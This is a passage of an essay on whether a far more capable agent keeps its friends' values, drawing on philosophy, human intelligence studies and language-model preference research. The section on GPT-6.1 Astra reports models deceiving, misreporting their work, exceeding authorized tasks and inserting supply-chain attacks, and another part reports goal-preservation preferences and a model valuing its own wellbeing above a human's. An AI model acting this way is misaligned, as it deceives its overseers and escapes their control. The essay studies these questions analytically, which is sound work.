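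The further the extrapolation goes, the less the result resembles Fred. Yudkowsky calls the distance between them short if Fred would readily agree after hearing the explanation, medium if he would first need a long education, and long if the present Fred would find the result incomprehensible. Paul followed a third of Ines's explanation of the soil research, so even if he would want the research after enough study, the distance is at least medium.

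Yudkowsky thinks that people should extrapolate each other's views only a short distance. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that, because people extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere in each other's lives. He expects different precautions to suit a superintelligent machine. Ines falls somewhere between ordinary people and such a machine. She may be able to predict what Paul would think after ten years of study, but she may also still assume, as people often do, that others would agree with her if they were sensible.

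Yudkowsky's full definition asks what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition matters most for a lone enhanced agent. People influence each other as they develop, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make them nicer. He does not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell.

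Ines knows more than she did and thinks faster, but nobody else was enhanced alongside her. If she concludes that it would be all right to mislead the donors, Paul can object but can't find the flaw in her reasoning. After she has won twenty such arguments, his objections will probably carry less weight with her. The values she reached by thinking alone for a long time might differ a good deal from those she and Paul would have reached if both had been through the treatment and had kept arguing with each other throughout.

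She could argue with an imagined Paul who had kept up with her, to make up for the lack of company. But she would be deciding how he developed, and he would probably share her blind spots.

Yudkowsky also suggests a way to use conclusions whose reasoning people today can't follow. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand. He thinks this would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not filling our lives with cheesecake. By the same rule, Paul should stop the foundation from throwing away its soil samples, but he needn't agree to spend the whole endowment on them.

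### The case for convergence

If there are moral truths and good reasoners can find them, Ines and Paul should move toward the same values because both are discovering the same truths. Their values would differ only because Ines was further along.

Philosophers often present this question as a dispute between Hume and Kant. According to the Oxford University Press blog post *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), followers of Hume hold that learning about the world shows people how to satisfy their desires but should not change them. Followers of Kant hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings should converge as they learn more. The post suggests a route to convergence from a premise both sides accept, that any agent benefits from understanding its world. An agent that understood the universe completely might discover a purpose in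 it, and the discovery might change what the agent wanted. This is possible, but there is little reason to expect it until someone can say what such a purpose would be like.

Petersen's more detailed argument starts with consistency over time. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Sharon Street worked out how such a person would have to live, using a character called Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on Tuesday she will care about the pain and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she seems more like two agents in conflict than one rational agent with an odd preference. He argues that a coherent agent has to expect cooperation from its later selves, and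 he believes that coherent reasoning, combined with a few beliefs any superintelligence would have, is enough for ethical behaviour.

The difficult step is from later selves to other people. Parfit argued that a person's tie to their distant future self is a matter of degree, made up of things like memory and intention. Someone persuaded by this might think they have no more reason to care about a stranger who will have their name in forty years than about a stranger who is alive now. But they could respond by caring less about their future self rather than more about other people. Petersen also mentions Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible.

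Converging on the truth would not necessarily bring Ines into agreement with Paul, either. The Oxford University Press post warns that superintelligent agents might come to share values in which human beings do not matter. If Ines moved towards the truth and Paul couldn't follow her reasons, he would be unable to tell her progress from drift.

### Why an intelligent agent might not care

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that he once believed greater intelligence would automatically bring greater goodness. As a teenager, he came to admire intelligence so much that he dismissed anyone who played it down. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought they were just denying the importance of intelligence again. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to build his code of ethics, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's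 Dilemma to a chimpanzee. He later called this "the real wrong turn".

The young Yudkowsky noticed that sophisticated ethics requires intelligence, but he inferred that intelligence was sufficient for it. His own moral reasoning also drew on ordinary human sympathies. One reader of his essay replied by imagining a cow that thinks superintelligence must imply supermorality just as a slaughterhouse bolt enters its brain. Another reader answered that more intelligence would let people make steak without killing cows. That may be right, but people would also have to want to avoid killing them.

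The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon defend a more careful version of the link. According to *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post about their paper, the usual case for extinction risk combines two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon object that the premises use different notions of intelligence. They argue that a machine that escaped human control would need every important human ability, including the ability to reason about ethics, so it could reflect on its goals and improve them.

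The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent can think about ethics without being committed to it. He considers a superintelligent machine that wants only to win at Go and asks whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the answer is no, and more intelligence only makes the machine less likely to believe otherwise. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing everyone would be bad and still pursue only wins at Go.

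Häggström says that ethics would reliably stop the machine only if three contested philosophical claims were all true: moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Someone who gave each claim a 70 per cent chance and treated them as independent would give the combination about a 34 per cent chance. Experience with people counts most against the third claim, since many people sincerely believe they should give up meat but keep eating it.

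Häggström admits that his own argument is somewhat circular. A biologist once asked him why a paperclip machine couldn't reflect and decide that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. He answered that a machine that did so had never had paperclips as its final goal. That answer assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what his opponents deny. It also fits people badly, since their final goals are often unclear even to themselves, so reflection could considerably change what Ines does.

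### The dispute over strong orthogonality

A forum dispute in 2026 showed how easily people on either side of this question can end up arguing about different claims. It followed *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the post about the resources needed to translate "paperclip" into each new physics. The post accepts *logical orthogonality*, the claim that among all possible minds there is a genius that wants only paperclips. It rejects *empirical orthogonality*, the claim that arbitrary and petty goals are still a plausible result after realistic training, self-modification and competition. It predicts that minds shaped by these processes will come to want more intelligence for its own sake.

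Critics replied that the orthogonality thesis had always been about which minds a skilled designer could build, not which minds win. In its strong form, as Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines it, creating an intelligent agent that pursues a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve that goal. This could be true even if competition eliminated every paperclip machine. But the post was also responding to a real habit. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible, and then arguing as if they had shown that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated.

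One part of the post's argument would apply to Ines even if she had no rivals. According to the post, human drives became less literal as people learned more. For example, a primate's wish for status somehow led to rockets and category theory. If goals generalize like this as intelligence grows, Ines's wish to prevent river blindness might become a wish to understand parasites, and later to understand everything. The example is suggestive but weak, because most people who build rockets still want status and would be hurt if a colleague got the credit.

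A reader also doubted the post's central prediction, pointing out that ants do very well without much intelligence and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might defeat a few clever ones. The post's author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future.

Neither view helps Paul much. If arbitrary goals are stable, intelligence will not bring Ines's values back towards his. If reflective minds come to value intelligence above everything else, she will move towards a goal that he has never had. The post itself says that its argument does not guarantee human morality.

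### If values are fragile, people may diverge too

Many AI safety researchers expect AI systems to diverge from human values but hope that people, given time to reflect, would mostly agree with one another. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what justifies treating the two cases differently.

He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. A future designed by someone who lacked just one human value might still be worthless. Without boredom, for example, people might spend eternity repeating a single excellent experience. The general argument is that two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices and disagree completely about the best possible future, because a powerful optimizer searches far beyond those ordinary choices.

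Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share a track for many stops, where it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes, but then they separate and end up on opposite sides of the map. Moral views may likewise agree for a long time and then diverge. Two people might help the same patients for years, one to relieve their distress and the other to restore their sight. If Ines found a way to make blind people perfectly content, the first would want to use it on everyone and close the eye clinics, and the second would be horrified.

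This whole argument applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith compares utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible with those who want only to prevent suffering. They read the same blogs and reason in the same style, but with unlimited power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other would prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with wonderful experiences inside a simulation, which Yudkowsky regards as a ruined future. Like the AI systems that researchers worry about, people have tangled motives, and each person sorts them out in their own way. Carlsmith calls the expectation that people would nevertheless converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

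The argument needs more than a small difference in values and a lot of optimization. Suppose we score every possible future by Ines's values ($I$) and by Paul's ($P$), in standard deviations from the average, and the scores have a correlation of $\rho$. If the relationship is the same everywhere, a future that scores $x$ for Ines will on average score

$$\mathbb{E}[P\mid I=x]=\rho x$$

for Paul. With a correlation of 0.9, a future that is 5 standard deviations better than average by Ines's values will be about 4.5 better by Paul's, and he should be delighted. He loses everything only if the correlation breaks down among extreme futures, as it does after the train lines separate. Carlsmith accepts that defenders of fragility have to say much more about when and why this happens. He also mentions Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular changes. Taking away boredom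 altogether is a much bigger change than having slightly less of it.

Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would create a far better future than a paperclip machine would, and that much of the horror comes from imagining any single agent with complete control. A commenter on his essay goes further, arguing that if it were bad for us whenever the world gained people who don't exactly share our values, ordinary population growth would be a disaster, and it doesn't seem to be one. This is a good reply to anyone who treats every difference in values as dangerous. It applies less well to Paul, because population growth mostly adds people who are about as powerful as those already there.

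### The order of the arguments

Two agents can also reach different conclusions after reflection when they start with exactly the same values and hear the same arguments. For example, two copies of an emulated Ines might each have an intuition that the foundation owes most to the patients already in its care, and a principle that only the number of people the foundation saves from blindness matters. Each copy trusts the intuition and the principle equally, at 60 out of 100.

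The accident argument is that the present patients are in the foundation's care only because its first clinic happened to open near them, and that accident can't create a special duty. The betrayal argument is that a surgeon who abandons a patient on the operating table to treat two strangers has wronged someone, so the number of people helped can't be all that matters. Each argument relies on one view to attack the other. Suppose an argument fails if a copy's trust in the view it relies on is more than 5 points below the copy's trust in the view it attacks. Otherwise, the argument lowers the copy's trust in the attacked view by 20 points.

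| | Trust in numbers | Trust in loyalty to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 60 | 60 |
| Copy 1 after the accident argument | 60 | 40 |
| Copy 1 after the betrayal argument as well | 60 | 40 |
| Copy 2 after the betrayal argument | 40 | 60 |
| Copy 2 after the accident argument as well | 40 | 60 |

Copy 1 now wants to save as many people as possible, and copy 2 wants to stay loyal to its patients. Both have followed the rule and considered both arguments. Reconsidering them would only make the copies disagree more, because each would again be convinced by the argument it already liked.

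A copy could avoid this by hearing both arguments before it adjusted anything. Both views would then fall to 40, and the copy would still be undecided. Greater intelligence might help, since Ines can keep far more arguments in mind at once than Paul can. But she can't consider every argument, and the ones she has already accepted will influence where she looks for more.

The order also stops mattering if a copy starts with a clear preference. A copy that starts at 70 for numbers and 50 for loyalty would end at 70 and 30 in either order. So in this model, path dependence affects the questions on which an agent is torn, and neither copy would decide that blindness is good. Ines and Paul may have been torn about more than they realized, because a small foundation with an effective drug seldom had to choose between its patients and anyone else.

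Häggström, crediting Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent's goals as tracing a path over time through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any point could be the end of such a path, while the Moral Realism Tall Order allows only one endpoint. There may instead be a moderate number of endpoints, each surrounded by a region from which reflection leads to it. Two agents in the same region would come to agree even if their goals started some distance apart, while agents with similar goals on opposite sides of a border would not. Nobody knows where these regions lie for people. Yudkowsky thought that Fred, if he had learned enough to write an AI, would probably have written different ones depending on how chance events affected his education.

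### Evolutionary debunking

A single argument could sometimes substantially change a good reasoner's values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine a family of philosophical arguments meant to discredit values by explaining where they came from.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. In an *evolutionary debunking argument*, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The argument is that selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, with no tendency to favour moral truth, so we have no good reason to trust those values.

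Some of these arguments target only certain values, such as selfishness, the desire for revenge or the belief that human beings matter more than animals. Others target all of morality. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. But an unsound argument can still change the mind of an agent who considers it.

Suppose Ines asks why she cares more about Paul than about a stranger in another country. A plausible answer is that people who favoured their allies had more surviving children. She decides that this doesn't justify favouring Paul, and she stops. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make an argument of this kind, which is meant to undermine selfish values but leave impartial concern for everyone intact. If Ines accepted it, she might still care just as much about preventing blindness but no longer care that Paul was her friend.

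Ines might go on to reject other values for the same reason, since honesty also helped our ancestors keep their allies, and horror at a child's suffering helped them raise children. Dale and Saad worry about a similar case, in which an AI system learns to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts, and then rejects the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. Paul could hear Ines's whole argument, be unable to answer it, and still keep his values. It is often reasonable to suspect an argument that would overturn a large part of what someone believes. Ines may have lost that caution because her clever arguments have usually turned out to be right.

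An agent could also use debunking to reach the values it prefers. If Ines found her duties to donors inconvenient, she could investigate the evolutionary origins of promise-keeping but not those of ambition. Dale and Saad point out that a system with some freedom in how it responds to each argument could remain acceptable after any single argument but end up far from its original values after a series of them.

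Keeping these arguments from her would probably fail. Dale and Saad expect a capable AI system to find or reinvent them. If it noticed that someone had hidden them, it might reasonably infer that the arguments would justify changing its values. Dale and Saad recommend building systems that err toward changing their values too little in response, as long as people can correct them later, because accepting a bad debunking argument could do permanent harm, while ignoring a good one leaves a mistaken value in place for a while. They compare civilization to a child, who can recover from most mistakes but not from adopting a goal that destroys the rest of its life.

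They also suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. An argument might convince a utilitarian system but not one that defends common-sense morality, and the parliament would then do nothing. If Ines is the only radically enhanced person, she has no such colleagues, because no one else can fully follow the arguments that convince her.

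## What is known about ability and values in people and in language models

Nobody has observed what radical enhancement does to a person's values. But people already differ in intelligence, and so do language models. If the more intelligent ones consistently had different values from the rest, Paul would have some reason to expect Ines's values to change in the same direction.

### Attitudes and moral questionnaires

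Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, compared the intelligence at age 10 of 7,070 participants in a long-running survey of people born in Britain in 1970 with their social attitudes at 30. Those who had scored higher as children were, on average, more opposed to racism, more supportive of working women, more socially liberal and more trusting of democratic politics. The association was strong and very similar for men and women. Educational qualifications accounted for part of it, but the social class of people's jobs accounted for none.

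A 30-year-old's opinions can't have changed a test score from twenty years earlier, but parents who read to their children and disapproved of racism could have influenced both. *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* reports a similar result from two British data sets totaling 15,874 people. Lower intelligence in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood, largely because it was associated with conservative ideology. One of the data sets is the same 1970 survey, so only the other is a new test.

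Schooling seems to influence which views abler people adopt. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) reports that, in a group of parents, ability strongly predicted a rejection of traditional norms among those who had been to college, and that the link grew stronger with more years of schooling. Perhaps abler students are quicker to absorb the opinions of the people around them, in which case they would become liberal at most universities today but might become orthodox at a seminary. If this is right, Ines's values could depend a good deal on whom she talks to after her treatment.

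*Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) describes two studies in which 1,320 people took ability tests and answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. The magazine GOOD reports that in both studies, people who scored higher on the ability tests endorsed all six less strongly. If ability only made people more liberal, we would expect lower ratings for authority and purity, but not for care and equality.

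The answers may partly reflect how people with higher cognitive ability fill in questionnaires. Someone who quickly thinks of an exception to "people should be loyal to their family" may choose a lower rating without being less loyal. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations* also notes that causation could be reversed, since people with weak moral intuitions might be drawn to abstract pursuits. Both samples came from the same Western, English-speaking country.

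### Giving, voting and cooperating

People's behaviour is better evidence than their questionnaire answers. Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, linked official Swedish records of ability, charitable giving, voting and car ownership for 1.2 million people. The ability scores came from tests at military enlistment. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), men who scored one standard deviation higher (15 IQ points) were 40 per cent more likely to give to charity, 31 per cent more likely to vote and 14 per cent more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. If 10 in 100 men with average scores gave to charity, about 14 in 100 of the higher-scoring men would.

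The much smaller group of women who had enlisted showed similar patterns for giving and voting, but their results for cars were not statistically significant, according to PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*. All three associations remained when Elinder and Erixson compared twins with each other. Twins grow up in the same home at the same time, so the family's wealth or attitudes can't explain why the higher-scoring twin gives more often.

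This is the strongest evidence that ability and concern for others go together in ordinary people, though it doesn't show why people give or vote. A person may give because a colleague asked, and someone who finds politics easy to follow may vote more without caring more about the country. The evidence doesn't directly contradict Zakharin and Bates, because a person can give money every month and still rate "care" at 3 out of 5.

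For the laboratory experiments in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. The participants played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better in any single round by not cooperating, but both do better if they keep cooperating. Over time the more intelligent groups cooperated much more. Differences in agreeableness and conscientiousness also had an effect, but it faded.

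The effect of intelligence was strong in games where a player had to weigh a gain now against a loss later. That suggests the more able players had worked out that cheating would lose them more later than it gained now, rather than that they were kinder. In the terms used for Ines, the experiment is about instrumental goals. It also compared groups of people with similar ability, so it is a better guide to how a hundred enhanced people would treat each other than to how Ines would treat Paul.

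A later experiment by members of the same team comes closer to her case. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell because abler players trusted a partner less when they knew the partner had a lower score. The players also played a game in which both wanted to choose the same option but each preferred a different one. When the two options were nearly as good for both players, the abler ones tried to force their own favourite, and the pair failed to coordinate more often.

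Everyone's final goals may have been the same in both conditions. The more able players had only learned that there was a gap in ability. Ines would know about her own gap from the first day.

### Measuring what a language model prefers

Researchers can put thousands of questions to a language model in an afternoon, so they can map its stated preferences in far more detail than a person's. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and made 23 models choose between two at a time. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference will often keep picking whichever option is labelled "A".

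They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Their method treats the utility of an outcome as slightly uncertain, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between outcomes $x$ and $y$, they divide the gap between the two means by the combined uncertainty:

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The probability that the model chooses $x$ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of $z$. If the means are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, then $z$ is 0.5 and the model should choose $x$ about 69 per cent of the time. The researchers fit the means and variances to some of the choices and check whether the fitted values predict the others.

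The predictions were more accurate for larger models, whose preferences were also more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak.

The utilities of larger models were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were trained on much the same text, and compare it to the growing similarity of large networks' representations. On American policy, most of the models clustered on the left.

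Some of the preferences were unpleasant. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people from country $X$,

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X,$$

and then worked out how many people from one country had the same utility as one person from another. By this measure GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

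These ratios sound more extreme than the choices behind them may have been, because when utility rises slowly with the number of lives, a modest preference produces a large ratio. Suppose $a$ is 0.2 for both countries and $b$ is 0.46 higher for Japan (both figures are invented). Since $0.2\times\ln 10$ is also 0.46, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life. But if the two variances add up to 1, a model choosing between one life from each country would pick the Japanese one only 68 per cent of the time.

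Other results were more reassuring. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force. Their preference for power without coercion was moderate and did not grow with capability.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models preferred to keep their current values. If a model preferred ending a famine to owning a horse, they added an outcome in which the model would come to prefer the horse. They then checked whether the model ranked such futures lower when the reversal was more drastic. This pattern was stronger in larger models, as goal preservation would predict. But the models were only comparing sentences, and the researchers say the result doesn't mean that present models resist changes to their values. In fact, they easily retrained a small model to choose more like a simulated panel of American citizens, raising its agreement with the panel from 73 to 91 per cent.

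### How much the preferences mean

Making a model choose can create the appearance of a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared lives in 11 countries and chose "no preference" for every pair when the scale had a neutral midpoint. A ranking of countries appeared again on a scale without one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that 24 models, when allowed to answer that two options were equal or that it depended, did so in 48 to 100 per cent of cases.

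It isn't clear which version of the question gets more honest answers. Companies train their models to treat people equally, so "no preference" may be a polite answer that hides a real preference. A hiring manager who says she has no preference between men and women, but picks the man whenever two candidates are tied, does prefer men. The neutral answers do show that the model drops any such preference when it is allowed to answer neutrally.

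In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models' preferences stay consistent as an outcome improves. For example, a charity might restore sight to 10 people, then 20, and so on through seven steps. A model that prefers the charity to a new public library at one step should prefer it at least as often at the next. The researchers built 100 of these sequences and compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes.

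On average, models' choices followed the right order in 59.5 per cent of cases. The test is strict because a model fails if its choices dip even slightly at one step, and seven different numbers in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries. Most models' choices moved broadly in the right direction. When models compared the steps of a ladder directly, they ranked them correctly about 97 per cent of the time, so they could tell which was better. They did worst on religion and personal freedom, where the people who wrote their training text disagree.

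The results contradict the claim that larger models are more coherent, at least within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family.

| GPT-5.4 model | Correct order without reasoning | Correct order with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason before answering helped all three models and let the smallest overtake the largest. But developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

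A preference should also make some difference to what an agent does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced choices with seven newer models and found equally coherent utilities, which predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each entry was for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

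The models could have done better work, because the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time when the researchers urged the models to try hard. When the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful, the judges preferred that work over work with no sponsor only about 40 per cent of the time. So the models' objection to obvious harm affected what they produced, but their finer rankings of countries and policies did not. Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer link between models' rankings and their answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, but choosing a painting is much more like the original test than writing an essay is.

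People have a similar gap between the values they state and the choices they make. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares ten leading models with 47 people on 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between any two models, and their average choices were almost as close to the people's. But the values that models reported on a questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values behind their choices, compared with 0.41 for the people.

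If Ines were like this, Paul would learn little by asking her whether she still cared about honesty. The near-perfect agreement in the dilemmas is encouraging for shared values, but it comes from averages, which can match even when individuals disagree about many single cases. Everyday dilemmas are also cases where different values still lead to the same judgments, like the shared stretch of track in Carlsmith's train comparison.

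### A newer model that behaved worse

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without checking first.

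The same model was better at complex work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. This suggests that the fault may come from training, since rewarding a model for finishing the job could also teach it to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. OpenAI has not confirmed this and plans to investigate. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company will keep the underlying model and train it further, so it evidently thinks more training can fix the fault.

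External tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar trend. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, put OpenAI's models in simulated computer networks and counted how often, without being asked, they slipped malicious code into software that other people rely on, which is called a supply-chain attack. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 made no such attacks in a smaller set of tests.

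Part of that rise may be due to skill, since the institute counted completed attacks and a weaker model that was just as willing might have failed halfway. The models may also have realized that the network was a simulation, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes understood that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

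GPT-6.1 Astra is only one case, and newspapers rarely report on models that behave as well as their predecessors. It still refutes the idea that a more capable model will automatically keep its predecessor's acceptable behaviour. The same company made both models, was trying to preserve that behaviour, and had strong commercial reasons to do so.

### From these studies to Ines

Within the ordinary human range, the evidence leans towards shared values surviving a difference in intelligence. More intelligent people tend to have somewhat different politics, and they give and vote more. They may also express weaker support for moral principles. Nothing in these studies suggests that someone 15 or 30 IQ points above her friends usually stops caring about what they care about. The main reason for caution comes from the experiments on disclosure, which concern trust.

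The Swedish trend can't continue all the way to Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 standard deviations. If each standard deviation multiplies the likelihood of giving to charity by 1.4, then 7 multiply it by $1.4^7$, or about 10.5. Starting from 10 givers in every 100 people, we would get 105. Data on ordinary Swedes can't show where the trend weakens or whether it reverses.

Comparing different people is also a poor way to find out what happens when one person changes. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice. But if a slow typist speeds up, she makes more mistakes. Similarly, people who have been clever all their lives may give more because of how others have treated them since childhood, and Ines would not gain that history by becoming more intelligent. Comparing twins removes the influence of the family, but it is still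 a comparison between two different people.

Researchers can measure very large gaps in ability between language models, but the models are not independent of one another. They learn from overlapping text, and their developers use similar methods and often want the same polite assistant, so agreement between models may reflect these shared influences. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values of successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models cluster more and more tightly. It also reports that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant shifts different models' values in different directions. So at least some of the change from one generation to the next comes from developers' choices, though intelligence may also contribute.

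Ajayi and colleagues compared the same models with and without time to reason. This is the closest thing to a change within one agent, because the trained network stays the same. With time to reason, preferences became more coherent in five of the six models tested both ways and less coherent in the sixth. But the study measured only how well a model's preferences fitted together, not whether the model kept the same preferences. If Ines made all her values consistent by giving up the ones she shared with Paul, she would count as more coherent by this measure.

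## How a far more capable agent may come to see others' goals

Ines could keep all her own goals and still change her mind about Paul's. After her treatment, she might think that he wants the right thing but is going about it badly, that most of what he enjoys is trivial compared with what she has discovered, or even that he counts for less than she does. Any of these opinions would give her a reason to set his wishes aside, and she could hold any of them while still being honest and well-meaning.

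### Overruling people for their own good

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and pull him back. Mill thinks this doesn't really interfere with the man's freedom, because freedom means doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Ines might see the drug programme as such a bridge. Paul wants fewer people to go blind, and she would think she was only stopping him from defeating his own purpose.

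Mill adds that if the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn the man but let him decide, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Mill makes an exception for children and delirious people, and an agent as intelligent as Ines might think the exception now covers everyone else.

Ines could most easily justify overruling Paul if she were almost certain, if delay would do serious harm, if he could not understand a warning in time, and if he could reverse her decision later. The soil research falls short on most of these conditions. Nobody could get the endowment back once she had spent it. The research might take twenty years to show results, and the drug works in the meantime, so she has time to keep explaining even if she is right about the soil.

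Ines could also mistake one of Paul's final goals for a bad plan. A doctor might think a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion has misjudged how to stay alive, when the patient understands the risk and cares more about obeying God than about surviving. Similarly, Paul may value keeping the foundation's promises to the villages that depend on it, or having a say in what it does, for its own sake. If Ines treats these wishes as inefficient ways of preventing blindness, she will override something he values while believing she has corrected an error.

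Parents often overrule small children, but the children grow up and can then say whether their parents were right. Paul will never become as capable as Ines, so she won't hear his considered opinion of what she did.

Paul has a difficulty of his own, because Ines would claim that soil research is the best way to prevent blindness whether she still shared his goal or merely needed his consent. Suppose he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she still shares it. Bayes' theorem gives the odds he should accept after hearing her claim:

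$$\frac{P(\text{shared}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{changed}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{shared})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{changed})}.$$

If she is equally likely to make the claim in both cases, the last fraction is 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A longer and more convincing explanation doesn't change the odds if she could have produced an equally convincing one for any plan.

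Paul might try to decide by comparing results. Suppose the drug prevents 100 cases of blindness a year, and Ines promises that soil research will prevent 300 (these figures are also invented). Suppose too that the research will prevent none if her goals have changed. Paul then does better on average by agreeing whenever he thinks the chance that her goals haven't changed is above one third. If she promised 10,000, any chance above 1 per cent would be enough. An agent that had stopped caring about blindness would therefore have a good reason to exaggerate, so Paul should trust her less as her promises grow. He would learn more from something she would be unlikely to do unless she still cared, such as paying for the drug with money she badly needs for her research.

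### Goods that only one of them can enjoy

Ines might agree that Paul knows how to get what he wants, but think that what he wants isn't worth much. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed a test for comparing pleasures. One pleasure is higher than another if almost everyone who knows both well prefers it and would not give it up for any amount of the other. He thought few people would agree to become a contented pig, and that if the pig disagreed, it was because it knew only its own side of the question.

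After her treatment, Ines knows both Paul's pleasures and her own, while he knows only his. If she says that an afternoon of her mathematics is better than a year of his fishing trips, Mill's test seems to make her the judge.

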